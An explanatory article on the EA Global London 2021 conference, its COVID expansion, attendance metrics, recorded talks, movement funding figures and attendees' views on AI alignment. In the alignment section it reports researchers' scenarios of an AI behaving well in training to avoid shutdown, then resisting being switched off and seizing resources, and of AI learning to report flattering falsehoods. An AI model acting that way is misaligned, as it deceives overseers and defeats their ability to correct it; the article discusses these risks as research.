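# EA Global: London 2021: the conference, its recorded talks and the place of AI in them

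## The October 2021 conference and what was recorded

EA Global: London 2021 was an effective altruism conference that ran from 29 to 31 October 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Its members give money, choose careers and found charities with that aim, in fields from global poverty and farm animals to preventing human extinction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs EA Global as its main conference series and publishes recordings of some of the talks.

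EA Global is for people already committed to the movement, who have to apply. In *Join EA Global*, CEA's Grimes (2021) asked applicants for London to show how they had used its ideas in their career, studies or donations. People newer to the movement could try an EAGx conference, which local organisers run with CEA's money and support.

### Back in person, mostly

The pandemic had pushed the series online. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) cancelled its March 2020 conference in San Francisco and instead held its first virtual conference on 21 and 22 March (CEA, *EA Global*, 2020). It hoped to make up for this with a bigger London conference that autumn, but all of its 2020 events ended up virtual. They drew over 4,000 attendees, according to *Save the dates* (Grimes, 2021), which also announced another online gathering, EA Global: Reconnect, for March 2021. CEA had planned the 2021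 London conference for April but moved it to October for a better chance of meeting in person.

London was therefore the first in-person EA Global since the pandemic began, and the first in about two years. CEA had already held other in-person events that year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's events team* (2021) describes a 191-person picnic in San Francisco on 11 July and the EA Meta Coordination Forum, a September meeting of 40 people who work on building the movement. CEA also supported picnics in New York and Boston in early October.

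The main venue was The Brewery in central London, which CEA had also used in 2019. CEA added part of the nearby Barbican centre and some marquees. About 900 people came in person and 630 took part online. The in-person event had 22 sessions, some of which CEA streamed or paired with a session for the online audience.

Online attendance was free and included live-streamed keynotes, 24 speed-meeting sessions and a profile on the event app. During the weekend, online and in-person attendees could not see each other's profiles.

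### The doubling

CEA had planned for about 500 people. In *Concern about the EA London COVID protocol* (2021), a forum post, someone under lockdown in Melbourne complained that the safety rules were unclear and that masks were optional. Amy Labenz, who ran CEA's events team, replied that every attendee had to be vaccinated. She added that the venue could hold 1,200 in some layouts, and that the planned 500 was 23% fewer than at London 2019 (which implies about 650 that year). The critic welcomed the clarifications but still wanted compulsory masks.

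After applications came in, CEA had over 300 people on the waiting list whom it rated as exceptional. After about a week of meetings, it raised the cap, first to 800 and by late October to around 1,000. The reassuring comparison with 2019 no longer held, and EA Global's *COVID Protocol* (2021) openly called the revised policy "less COVID cautious", giving the admission of more people as the reason. The protocol required full vaccination and a rapid test within 48 hours before the event, though CEA took attendees' word on the test. Anyone no longer comfortable attending could get a refund for their ticket, travel and accommodation.

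The conference took place during a COVID wave in the UK. A week later, an attendee published *Should EA Global London 2021 have been expanded?* (2021), a critique that gives a confidence level for each claim. The author thought the conference was excellent and was "highly uncertain" whether expanding it had been a mistake, but was most confident in criticising CEA's lack of openness. CEA told attendees that it had consulted its COVID advisory board and pointed them to a risk calculator, but it published no estimate of its own when it announced the expansion. A forum user who asked for one waited more than a week without an answer.

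The author also thought that CEA should have seen the waiting list coming, since EA Global had turned people away for years. CEA had deliberately kept its conferences small after feedback that the 2016 event, with about 1,000 people, was too big, and it had not publicly explained why it had changed its mind. Refunds were only a partial remedy, because people are much less likely to cancel a booking than to decide not to book in the first place. The precautions on site looked half-hearted to the author, since most windows stayed shut and the marquees were well sealed.

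A new member of CEA's events team agreed that the team should have planned further ahead, explained itself better and pushed the venue harder about the windows. The applicants were better than the team had expected, the staff member wrote, and this became clear only after applications opened in September. CEA stood by the decision itself. In its model, infection risk depended mainly on how tightly people were packed. The Barbican rooms and marquees had roughly doubled the space for lunch and other sessions, so by CEA's reasoning the risk per person had risen by much less than 100%.

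Labenz added that a member of the advisory board had roughly calculated the COVID cost at about 1% of the event's other costs, mainly attendees' time. She thought the expansion might have raised this to around 2%. She also said the team had very little slack, as she had been its only full-time member for much of 2021.

CEA learned of about four COVID cases that might have started at the conference, which it considered close to the background rate for a thousand people in the UK at the time. There may have been more, since not everyone was tested afterwards, although many attendees needed tests to fly home. In-person attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 9.1 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for London 2019. These ratings leave out people who stayed away because of the risk and people the rules excluded, such as those vaccinated with Russia's Sputnik V. CEA accepted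 this point when a commenter raised it, and promised to follow up with them.

On the results, then, CEA has the stronger argument. The complaint about process still holds, because the advisory board member made the 1% calculation after the decision. CEA thought the benefits so clearly outweighed the costs that a detailed estimate would have wasted time. CEA may well have been right, but attendees could not check this when deciding whether to come.

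### Counting connections

CEA judges a conference mainly by the number of "connections" it produces. A connection is a new contact whom an attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour. After the event CEA asks attendees how many they made, takes the average and multiplies it by the number of attendees. For London:

- In person: 900 × 10.24 ≈ 9,200
- Online: 630 × 2.41 ≈ 1,500
- Total: about 10,700

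(If two people each name the other, the method counts two connections.)

Before the event, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) projected 11,285 connections, assuming that 950 people in person would make 8.3 each and 850 people online would make 4 each. The actual total was close to this because two large errors partly cancelled out. In-person attendees made about 1,300 more connections than projected, while online attendees made almost 1,900 fewer, as there were fewer of them and each made fewer connections than expected. CEA said afterwards that it might run virtual and in-person conferences separately in future.

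It also credited the expansion with around 3,900 of the connections. That is what about 380 extra people would produce at the in-person average.

The total number of connections is an estimate from a survey that about 74% of in-person attendees answered, but only 39% of those online. CEA expected this method to overestimate the total, because people who are more involved in a conference probably make more connections and are also more likely to fill in the survey. It checked whether people who responded before it offered free books as an incentive reported more connections than those who responded later, and broadly they did not. If everyone who didn't respond had made no connections, the total would still be about 7,400.

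A regular attendee raised a more serious objection in the comments on CEA's results, saying that the measure captures the quantity of connections but not their quality. Suppose a conference consists of junior people looking for opportunities and senior people offering them. Doubling the number of juniors creates many new contacts between juniors, but the seniors have to talk to more people to find a good match. The total number of contacts rises even if the number of useful ones does not. The commenter had found the average participant less promising than in earlier years, but granted that becoming more senior might have affected this impression. They suggested asking people some months later whether they had followed up on their connections.

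CEA basically agreed. It called the count one decent proxy among several and said it was working on a measure of connections that produce results and already planned to follow up with attendees. It added that about 80% of attendees reported making an important professional connection, roughly the same share as at earlier conferences. The share held steady while the event grew, which is some evidence against the dilution story. But attendees made this judgement soon after the event, and the figure covers only whether they made at least one such connection, not how many they made or what came of them.

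CEA's count of new contacts weights them all equally, so it doesn't show how much a single conversation can matter to an attendee. *Please post reflections on EA Global* (Lizka and Labenz, 2021) invited people to describe their conference, and the software developer Yonatan Cale replied that he had talked to eight potential mentees. On the second evening he also wrote to many people he considered important, mostly to ask for career advice. Almost all of them turned him down, but one agreed to meet, and that conversation persuaded him that the people running the movement "are only humans" and that he could do such things himself.

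### The recordings

Attendees reported around 12 one-to-one meetings each, which CEA encouraged them to prioritize. The talks were thus a modest part of the weekend, and only some of them are in the public record. *Explore every episode of EA Talks*, a listing of the podcast that carries EA Global talks, has ten recordings from London 2021, totalling a little over seven and a half hours. They appeared there between 28 May and 11 June 2022, at least seven months after the event.

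| Speaker | Title | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Edmonds | Responding to evidence | Changing one's beliefs in response to new information | 61 min |
| Devon Fritz, Joan Gass, Jona Glade and Meg Tong | Workplace and professional EA groups | Keeping people involved when they work outside EA organisations | 33 min |
| Habiba Islam | 80,000 Hours careers workshop | Career strategy | 32 min |
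| Habiba Islam | Careers strategies and building aptitudes | Career strategy | 60 min |
| Max Dalton | Help find your dream colleague | Mentoring younger people | 22 min |
| Joan Gass | Campus specialists | Full-time work with university groups | 31 min |
| Benjamin Todd | The state of effective altruism | The movement's growth, money and priorities | 46 min |
| Will MacAskill | Fireside chat | Conversation with the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA | 59 min |
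| Joan Rohlfing and Carl Robichaud | Beyond The Precipice | Nuclear risk | 57 min |
| Joey Savoie, with Nikita Patel for questions | What it really takes to found a high impact charity | Starting charities | 59 min |

The two Islam recordings have the same description word for word, so only their titles and lengths tell them apart.

Most of the listed recordings concern the movement's money, its people and how to get more of them, but three are somewhat different. Edmonds ran a workshop on the odds form of Bayes' theorem. In this form, the new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Because few people can do this on the spot, participants practised "trigger-action plans", which are fixed responses chosen in advance for particular cues.

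Rohlfing and Robichaud gave the only talk about a specific global threat. They argued that the dominant strategy for preventing the use of nuclear weapons had not adapted to current dangers, and that the world needed a system whose failure could not bring down civilisation. They wanted effective altruists to prioritise the problem more. Savoie's organisation, Charity Entrepreneurship, trains and funds people who start charities. He argued that starting a charity can be an exceptionally high-impact career for people with traits most would not expect in a founder. Patel, who joined him for questions, had co-founded one such charity, Fortify Health.

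None of the ten recordings is labelled as being about AI, and no other recording from the conference with that label has been found. AI was still on the programme, since the conference included a speed-meeting session on AI safety. There were also more than twice as many in-person sessions as recordings, so other sessions may have covered it too.

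## What the recorded talks said about money, people and careers

Benjamin Todd's "The state of effective altruism" contains the most figures of the ten recorded talks and is the best documented in writing. Todd co-founded and ran 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers. The charity's *The growth of effective altruism* includes a transcript of the half-hour talk. Todd had published most of his estimates that summer, so readers can check how he got them.

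Todd was answering people who said the movement had stopped growing. *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?*, for example, is a forum post that noted that Google searches for "effective altruism" had peaked in 2017 and then fallen back to roughly their 2015 level. Todd agreed that flat searches were bad. But they only show how many people come across the movement each year, and he cared more about how many deeply involved people and how much money it already had.

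### Two fortunes

Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, almost five times as much as in 2015. He put the growth at 37% a year.

*Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), his July article for 80,000 Hours, breaks down the total of about $46 billion. About $22.5 billion was 90% of the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made from Facebook. He and Cari Tuna back Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder and now called Coefficient Giving. Another $16.5 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Everyone else accounted for about $7 billion, so the first two sources made up 85% of the total.

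In July Todd thought the total could easily be off by $10 billion, but in London he said it could be off by a factor of five either way, which means anything from $9 billion to $230 billion. His growth rate is also a bit high, because he spread the increase over five years and 2015 to July 2021 is closer to six. Six years would give about 29% a year. Without FTX, which did not exist in 2015, the total had grown about threefold.

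The July article warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash. Todd did not repeat this warning in London, a year before FTX collapsed. He said there that Bankman-Fried had become five or six billion dollars richer since the summer.

The movement was spending about $400 million a year, or roughly 1% of its capital. About 60% of this came through Open Philanthropy and 20% from donors who follow the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In a 2020 survey of leading figures in the movement, the median view was that it should spend 3% of its capital a year. Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away everything in their lifetimes, and Todd thought this would require spending about $1 billion a year fairly soon.

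### 2,300 people, perhaps 10,000 one day

Todd estimated that there were about 2,300 highly engaged members in 2019, using a method from *EA Survey 2019* by the research group Rethink Priorities. The survey asked people to rate their involvement from 1 to 5. A 4 means something like having attended an EA Global or applied for career coaching, and a 5 means heavy involvement, such as working at an EA organisation. Of the respondents, 926 chose 4 or 5. If 40% of such people took the survey, there were 926 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 2,300 of them, including about 1,140 at level 5.

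The researchers estimated the 40% from groups whose size was roughly known. In a poll of staff at three organisations, 11 of 28 (39%) said they had taken the survey. The researchers also compared the survey's 613 forum members with about 1,500 active forum accounts (40%), and its 907 local group members with about 2,100 regular attendees (43%). The three figures are close, but people who answer a staff poll are probably also more likely to answer a survey.

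The growth figure is much less certain. About the same number of highly engaged people answered in 2020, so almost all of the 13% growth Todd estimated comes from a drop in the estimated response rate, which must have gone from 40% to around 35%. Todd acknowledged the uncertainty, saying his other methods gave anything from zero to 30%.

He then roughly projected that, with a constant flow of new people, the group would eventually level off at around 10,000 highly engaged members. He guessed that about 3% of them left each year. At 10,000 members, 300 would leave each year, so he was implicitly assuming that about 300 new highly engaged members joined each year.

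Todd said the movement would "naturally drift up" to 10,000 people, but that it would take a while. On these assumptions, getting halfway from 2,300 to 10,000 would take about 23 years. The final size also depends heavily on the assumption that 3% of people leave each year, a figure Todd called very uncertain. If 6% left each year, 300 recruits a year would sustain only 5,000 people.

Keeping people is therefore worth about as much as finding them. The panel on workplace and professional groups discussed networks for members in finance and consulting as a possible way to keep them involved, according to its description in *Explore every episode of EA Talks*.

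### Who worked on what

Todd also compared where the money went with what the most engaged people worked on. The fuller figures are in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), and these are the main ones:

| Cause | Share of money, 2019 | Share of most engaged people, 2019 | Money and labour combined | Ideal share, according to movement leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
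| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| AI | 10% | 18% | 13% | 28% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Movement building, cause prioritisation and rationality | 6% | 37% | 17% | 23% |
| Near-term climate change and mental health | under 1% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Broad longtermism | almost none | no separate figure | 1% | 9% |

(The people column covers level 5 only. Todd at first took 2,300 to be the number at that level and corrected this in October. He had checked that the breakdown for level 4 was very similar, so the percentages hardly change.)

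Global health had by far the most money. Among the most engaged people AI came first, with movement building next at 15%. Todd said this difference was "exactly what we should hope for in some ways". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In some causes, donors can hire people from outside the movement to do very useful work. Global health is one, so it can absorb a lot of money quickly.
2. In other causes they can't. People who don't believe in effective altruism won't build the movement, and AI alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, had no comparable field to hire from.
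3. Committed members are scarce. (Todd left this step unstated, but the argument needs it.)
4. So committed members should work where it is hardest to hire anyone else.

Biosecurity is the best evidence for Todd's argument. It received about as much money as AI ($41 million a year against $40 million) but had less than a quarter of AI's share of the most engaged people. Todd had noted in July that biosecurity already had a conventional research community, while AI safety had none.

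Climate change and mental health don't fit at all with the idea that committed members mostly went where outsiders were hard to find. Both have large established professions, yet 12% of the most engaged people worked on them, three times as many as on biosecurity, even though the two areas received only about $2 million a year of the movement's money.

Presumably many people work on what they think is important. That could explain the AI figure too, since the leaders surveyed wanted AI to have a larger share of resources than any other cause.

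Another reason for global health's large share of the money, according to Todd, is that GiveWell attracts many donors who won't fund anything else. Without the roughly $100 million a year he attributed to them, global health's share would fall from 44% to 27%, but it would still be the largest.

Finally, the argument is about alignment, but the 18% covers all work on AI. Some of that work was on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. A funder of governance work could recruit lawyers and security analysts who had never heard of effective altruism.

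Todd's argument seems like reasonable career advice for 2021 but a poor explanation of the whole table. Even the advice would go out of date, because each researcher the insiders trained would make the next one easier to hire.

### The missing money for AI

To compare causes overall, Todd valued a year of anyone's work at $100,000 and added this to the funding. He then compared each cause's share of the total with the share that leading figures in the movement had called ideal.

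In his talk, Todd identified broad longtermism as the biggest gap. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People working on the broad kind try to make society better at handling big risks in general, for example by improving how institutions make decisions or preventing wars between great powers. Leaders thought broad longtermism should get 5% to 15% of resources, but Todd estimated that it got under 1%.

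Todd made clear that broad longtermism had the biggest gap in proportional terms, but AI's was larger in dollars. Based on his total of $652 million a year, AI was about $100 million short of its ideal share and broad longtermism was about $50 million short. 80,000 Hours' August article says that leaders and forum members wanted significantly more for AI safety, but Todd did not mention the AI gap in London.

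Todd warned that the results were very sensitive to how money and labour are added together, and that his value of $100,000 for a year of work could be wrong by a factor of ten. If a year of work is worth $1 million, global health's share falls from 30% to 11%, close to the 9% that leaders wanted, so most of its apparent excess disappears. AI's share stays between 10% and 17% whether the value is ten times too high or too low, well below the 28% they wanted. AI's shortfall is therefore the more reliable finding, if the ideal shares can be trusted. Those shares came from a meeting with many staff of longtermist organisations, and he acknowledged that this may have influenced the answers.

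### Plenty of money, but not for you

Todd saw two options for the $46 billion available to funders. They could find the most scalable way to do good and spend quickly. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, could absorb billions, as could research into green energy. The other option, which funders were taking, was to wait for something better.

Funders applied a funding bar, the cost-effectiveness a project must reach before they will pay for it. Todd put the bar for global development at about the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. GiveWell rated the foundation 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly.

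The funding bar for longtermist projects was harder to define. Todd suggested that a project with a reasonable chance of doing something useful in AI safety, or in preventing catastrophic pandemics, had a reasonable chance of funding. Funders hoped such projects would be at least ten times as effective as green energy research. But early estimates tend to be too optimistic, so a new charity might have to aim ten times higher than that. This bar was an odd fit for AI safety because nobody could measure the results of alignment research the way one can count bed nets. In practice, a project met it by persuading a grantmaker.

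Todd also took back the phrase "funding overhang", which he had used in July and illustrated with "semi-made-up" numbers. In his example, the movement has $50 billion and 7,500 people, and its donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, which costs $225 million a year. Donors could withdraw 2% of the $50 billion, or $1 billion, every year indefinitely, so $775 million a year would go unspent.

In London he said that this way of talking had confused people, because it made funding sound easy to get. His earlier claim that the movement was "talent constrained" had likewise made jobs sound easy to get. He advised against both terms. A lot of money was available, he said, but only for projects that cleared a very high bar. He still estimated that funders had far more money than they could find good uses for.

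### Thinking bigger

Todd thought members should be more ambitious, and Bankman-Fried was his main example. Around 2015 the movement had perhaps 1,000 highly engaged people, and one of them, Bankman-Fried, had since become the world's richest person under 30. Todd called those "pretty good odds", but he based them on a single case, which he chose because it had worked out.

His other argument was about scale. Many of the movement's projects, including 80,000 Hours itself, would struggle to spend more than $10 million a year effectively. To get from $400 million a year to over $1 billion, the movement would have to grow massively or find projects that could use far more money. Todd called these "megaprojects", meaning projects that could spend $100 million a year cost-effectively. He said he didn't know what they should be, but passed on three ideas:

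- A global screening programme to detect new pathogens
- A school or university inspired by effective altruism
- Becoming the biggest funder of nuclear security, since the MacArthur Foundation, which had held that position, was leaving the field

None of these is about AI, although Todd did see AI as a field for ambitious people. In July, his list of people the movement especially needed had included someone who could lead an AI research lab.

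He did not explain the omission, but an objection to megaprojects suggests one possible reason. According to the forum post *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, it is very hard for a charity to spend more than $100 million a year unless it delivers a physical product. A research group with that budget, spending half of it on staff at $200,000 each, would need 250 employees. By Todd's figures, only about 430 highly engaged people worked on AI, so one megaproject would have taken more than half of them if alignment needed committed insiders. Computing power might be a way around this limit, since an AI lab can spend almost any amount on it.

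*Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* raises a simpler problem, which is that the definition is about how much a project can spend, when what matters is how much it achieves. Todd's definition does require the spending to be cost-effective, but people might easily remember only the $100 million.

Todd mentioned AI by name three times in the talk and said nothing about how soon powerful systems might arrive. About 15 minutes of audience questions followed, but 80,000 Hours left them out of the transcript, so it does not show whether anyone asked about AI.

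### What to do with a career

If money was plentiful and good projects scarce, the most valuable people were those who could turn money into good projects. Todd wanted more grantmakers, researchers with ideas for large projects, founders and managers, along with recruiters and support staff for them. He would often prefer one good person in such a role, especially a senior one, to someone donating millions of dollars a year, and in some cases to over $10 million. So he encouraged people who were earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) to apply for these roles and see whether any suited them.

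In July Todd had estimated that the areas 80,000 Hours most recommended had about 240 supporting roles a year, and that perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for such jobs. His slogan in London was to limit your downsides and then aim high, starting with a backup plan. He also said that jobs in government or journalism could do a lot of good without needing any of the movement's money.

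The published descriptions give only an outline of the other career talks. Habiba Islam's two sessions covered an approach to career choice that Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had written for longtermists. It focuses on building "aptitudes". Islam went through the framework and explained what she found useful in it and some reservations she had.

Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, argued for working full-time with university groups after graduating. In many careers people need decades to build expertise and influence, but she argued that people in their early twenties might already be able to have an outsized impact in this work. She also discussed how to tell whether it would be a good fit.

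Max Dalton spoke to people already working in research, policy or operations. He thought they should spend some of their time mentoring and advising younger people, to build the field they would want to be part of in five years. This applies to any cause, but it is particularly relevant to alignment if Todd was right that there was hardly a field to hire from, since research alone would not ease that shortage.

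Will MacAskill's fireside chat seems the most likely of the recordings to discuss AI, since he was finishing a book on longtermism, *What We Owe The Future*. But EA Global's *Fireside chat* (2022) comes with only a short biography, which mentions the book but not AI. His later statements are a poor guide to what he might have said in London, because he later told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view on how soon human-level AI might arrive.

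## AI alignment and AI governance among attendees in autumn 2021

None of the ten recordings has AI as its announced subject, but AI researchers came to the conference, and at least one person flew in mainly to meet them.

Rohin Shah, who worked on the technical safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, attended in person. On the first morning he posted a long list of complaints about the conference app under Grimes's invitation to virtual attendees. One was that he couldn't find a way to cancel a one-to-one meeting that clashed with a discussion he was leading. He did not mention the subject, though alignment is the obvious guess given his job.

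The podcast that carried the London talks did publish talks on AI at other times. *Explore every episode of EA Talks* lists several from August 2022 that the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had first published, including one by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. Perhaps AI came up in London mostly in small discussions and speed meetings, which would make poor recordings.

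### Half an hour with a researcher

A doctoral student gave the fullest account of what the weekend offered someone in AI safety, in a post on the movement's forum. He was finishing his PhD and wanted a postdoctoral position or something similar in the field. He was also applying for a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, and hoped to discuss his research proposal with people who knew the subject. The trip cost him little because he used flight vouchers that were about to expire and took the eighth bed in a room with members of the Yale and Georgetown groups.

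As soon as he had access to the app, he looked for people at organisations that might be useful to him and booked meetings, mostly with strangers. He met Geoffrey Irving, another DeepMind safety researcher, and managers of a fund for longtermist projects. He also asked Victoria Krakovna, who worked at DeepMind too, a question, and ran into friends from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to safety research.

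He wrote that people without a reputation often find it hard to talk to well-known people at academic conferences. At EA Global, they each gave him half an hour and useful feedback on his proposal. He thought any one of the three days would have justified the trip. He did not mention whether he got the grant. Nobody had a solution to his other problem, that a good research post would probably take him far from his girlfriend in Spain.

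He spent little time in workshops and speed meetings. He skipped the one on AI safety, the conference's only documented AI session, despite having a strong reason to attend, and afterwards wondered whether he should have gone.

Shah, Irving and Krakovna all worked at DeepMind. That may only be because the conference was in London, where DeepMind is based, and three people are too few to show what the 900 attendees thought.

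### Inner and outer alignment

The Future of Life Institute released the two-hour interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* on 2 November 2021, two days after the conference ended. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The interview is the most detailed record of what a known attendee believed about AI that autumn.

Shah would count a scheduling assistant that sends emails its owner never wanted as an alignment failure, but not an AI system that bombs a city for a terrorist, because that system does what its designer intended. He also focused on what a system is trying to do rather than on its mistakes. He thought a very capable system with the right aim could cause a catastrophe but was unlikely to.

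Outer alignment concerns whether the training rewards the right thing. If developers want true answers but reward a system for repeating what credible-looking websites say, the system learns to repeat those websites even when they are wrong. People who rate answers can cause the same problem if they know less than the system does, because they will mark down a true answer they believe is false.

Inner alignment concerns what a system does in new situations, even if the rewards were right throughout training. Shah's example was an experiment with CoinRun, a simple platform game. Researchers trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles and collect a coin. The coin always sat at the far right of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but ran to the far right and stayed there.

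Shah thought most researchers in the field would have predicted this result if someone had described the setup to them. The experiment shows that a system can learn the wrong goal, but it is weak evidence that a system might learn a bizarre one.

He also thought the question of whether a failure was inner or outer was often confused, especially for systems trained on human feedback. Classifying a failure in a new situation requires knowing what feedback people would have given there, and often there is no clear answer.

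### From a coin to extinction

Extinction would take a far more capable system. Such a system might learn a goal that nobody intended. The usual example is making paperclips, because almost any goal would lead to the same result. The system would behave well during training, since its developers would otherwise switch it off, so they could learn little about its goal from its good behaviour. Once it could stop people from switching it off, it would use every resource it could get to pursue that goal, including those people need to survive.

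Shah also described a slower route to catastrophe, which he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People reward AI systems for providing information that looks good, so the systems learn to provide good news whether or not it is true. For example, official figures might show no crime while crime was rising. Shah was unsure whether this would kill everyone, but thought it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

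Of the steps in the argument, Shah was least convinced that a trained system would pursue any goal as relentlessly as a paperclip maximiser. Evolution produced humans by a process somewhat like training, and very few humans behave that way. But the comparison also supports the case for worrying. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people use contraception, so such a process can produce capable beings with goals quite different from what it selected for.

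Shah took both points seriously and said he might have become slightly more uncertain in the past year or two, but he still considered the work clearly worthwhile. He compared the situation to a pan on a lit stove. The pan might not burn you, because someone may have put it there only seconds ago, but you would want a good reason to believe that before touching it.

He put the chance that misaligned AI would cause human extinction at about 5%, or 10% if longtermists did nothing to prevent it. If nobody at all tried to prevent it, he thought the chance might be from 33% to 70%. He was largely repeating the first two numbers from earlier interviews, and he called the methods for producing such estimates "utterly arbitrary".

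In these estimates, most of the reduction in risk comes from people other than longtermists. They cut it from at least 33% to 10%, and longtermists then cut it to 5%. That is hard to reconcile with Todd's view that alignment depended on committed members. Both could be right if outsiders mostly got involved later, once the problems were obvious. Shah himself doubted that companies would notice hidden failures without teams specifically looking for them.

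### The turn to large models

Shah said the field's biggest recent trend was its attention to large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Stanford researchers had just named the broader category "foundation models". Developers build one by training a very large neural network on a huge amount of unlabeled data. GPT-3, for instance, learned to predict the next word in a text. A network trained this way learns spelling and grammar, and eventually facts about the world, because they all improve its predictions.

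The result is a model with a lot of knowledge but no built-in goal. Developers then get it to do a task by writing a prompt or by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). GPT-3 could often start on a simple task after two or three examples, while a model without that earlier training might need thousands.

Alignment researchers had long worked on getting AI systems to do tasks for which nobody can write down an exact reward. By autumn 2021, they could test their methods on models capable of such tasks. A team at OpenAI had used human feedback to train a model to summarise news articles, and then whole books by splitting them into parts.

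These models also suggested a concrete path to AGI. If developers kept making them larger and training them on more varied data, the rules of thumb they learned might become as good as human thinking. For dates, Shah cited a report by Cotra that estimated when neural networks would roughly match the human brain in size. He recalled its middle 50% range as about 2035 to 2070 or 2080, then revised the lower end to probably 2040. He was not confident enough that AGI was coming soon to urge policymakers to act before experts agreed on it.

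### Less than 10%

Others were far more pessimistic. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* is a series of informal chat logs that began to appear in November. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Richard Ngo of OpenAI argued with him at length, and Shah, Cotra and Christiano also took part. There is no sign that Yudkowsky or Ngo attended the London conference.

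In their second discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated "consequentialism", which here means choosing actions based on their consequences. Both thought that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but they disagreed about how much else might change before anyone built one.

Ngo began with Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for the importance of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it. Deep learning then surprisingly produced powerful systems without it, largely through more computing power. Ngo thought the argument from consequentialism to extinction relied on an unstated premise that nothing similar would make consequentialism less relevant. Another surprising revolution would make that premise harder to believe, even if nobody could predict what it would be.

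Yudkowsky replied that his old argument was about what happens once AI is very capable, and that it still held. By analogy, he said, a start-up that fails because it can't hire programmers hasn't shown that serving a million users is easy. He agreed that another revolution might come, but compared expecting a particular benefit from it to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had matched.

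Yudkowsky is right that a surprise need not be pleasant, and faster progress through computing power would leave less time to solve alignment. Ngo's point is still a good reason to avoid near-certainty, but it isn't strong enough to justify optimism.

Yudkowsky had also said that people should be ready for a "miracle" they could not foresee, because the last hope was now a surprise. Ngo asked how likely he thought a miracle was to save humanity. Yudkowsky was reluctant to give a number, so Ngo asked whether it was more or less than 10%. Yudkowsky said it was less, mostly because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a lucky break. Ngo had assumed that a miracle meant something with almost no chance of happening, so after this answer he was much less sure how much they disagreed.

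Yudkowsky's answer, that only a miracle could save humanity, implies a chance of disaster above 90%, while Shah's estimate was 5%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they are very far apart. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which Edmonds taught at the conference, moving from 5% to 90% takes evidence that is 171 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. Shah knew that some smart people put the chance above 90%, at least if the world did nothing about the problem. He disagreed with them and said he didn't really know why.

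Nate Soares, also of MIRI, suggested that the disagreement was more specifically about whether there would be a long period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous. Researchers could use such a period to study AI and learn to align dangerous AI before it arrives. Yudkowsky's pessimism makes much more sense without one. The series closed with a discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, who began by going back over his debate with Ngo.

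### Accident, misuse and structure

Alignment failures were not the only thing people worried about. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave a talk to the city's effective altruism group in February 2022 in which he divided the risks from AI into three kinds. He took the division from the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. His examples went roughly like this:

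| Kind of risk | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An algorithm gets students' exam grades wrong | A very capable system pursues goals that conflict with human values |
| Misuse | Criminals use AI for cyberattacks | A dictator uses AI to make his rule very hard to end |
| Structural | Automated trading programs interact and crash the stock market | Competition between powerful AI systems leads to war or wastes vast resources |

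The structural cases involve no malicious use of AI and don't require any single system to fail. Belfield's most vivid example was a "flash war", in which automated defences on the border between North and South Korea trigger each other too fast for people to intervene.

Shah used the same three categories in his interview. On most days he thought structural risks were more likely than accidents to end badly, and he worried least about misuse. He worked on alignment anyway, partly because it suited him better. Alignment also seemed to have one or two core problems, so one or two solutions might remove most of the risk, while each structural risk would probably need its own solution.

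Belfield wanted to avoid two extremes: races, in which companies or states skimp on safety to be first, and dominance, in which a single company or country makes huge decisions on everyone's behalf. He thought AI governance researchers had neglected dominance. He suggested cooperation between companies and arms control between states to prevent races, and competition law and international constraints to prevent dominance. These remedies can conflict, since breaking up a dominant company creates more competitors who might race each other.

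He also expected the EU's AI Act, with its safety requirements for high-risk systems, to pass in November 2022, but it did not pass until 2024. Few people were calling for action to prevent human extinction. When YouGov asked British people in 2022 about the most likely causes of human extinction, AI and robots came near the bottom, between a religious apocalypse and an alien invasion.

### Money without a plan

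Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, gave his own view of why it was hard to spend money on the subject as fast as Open Philanthropy wanted. He saw three bottlenecks:

1. There were only a few thousand longtermists in the world, by his estimate, and few of them had the right skills and interests.
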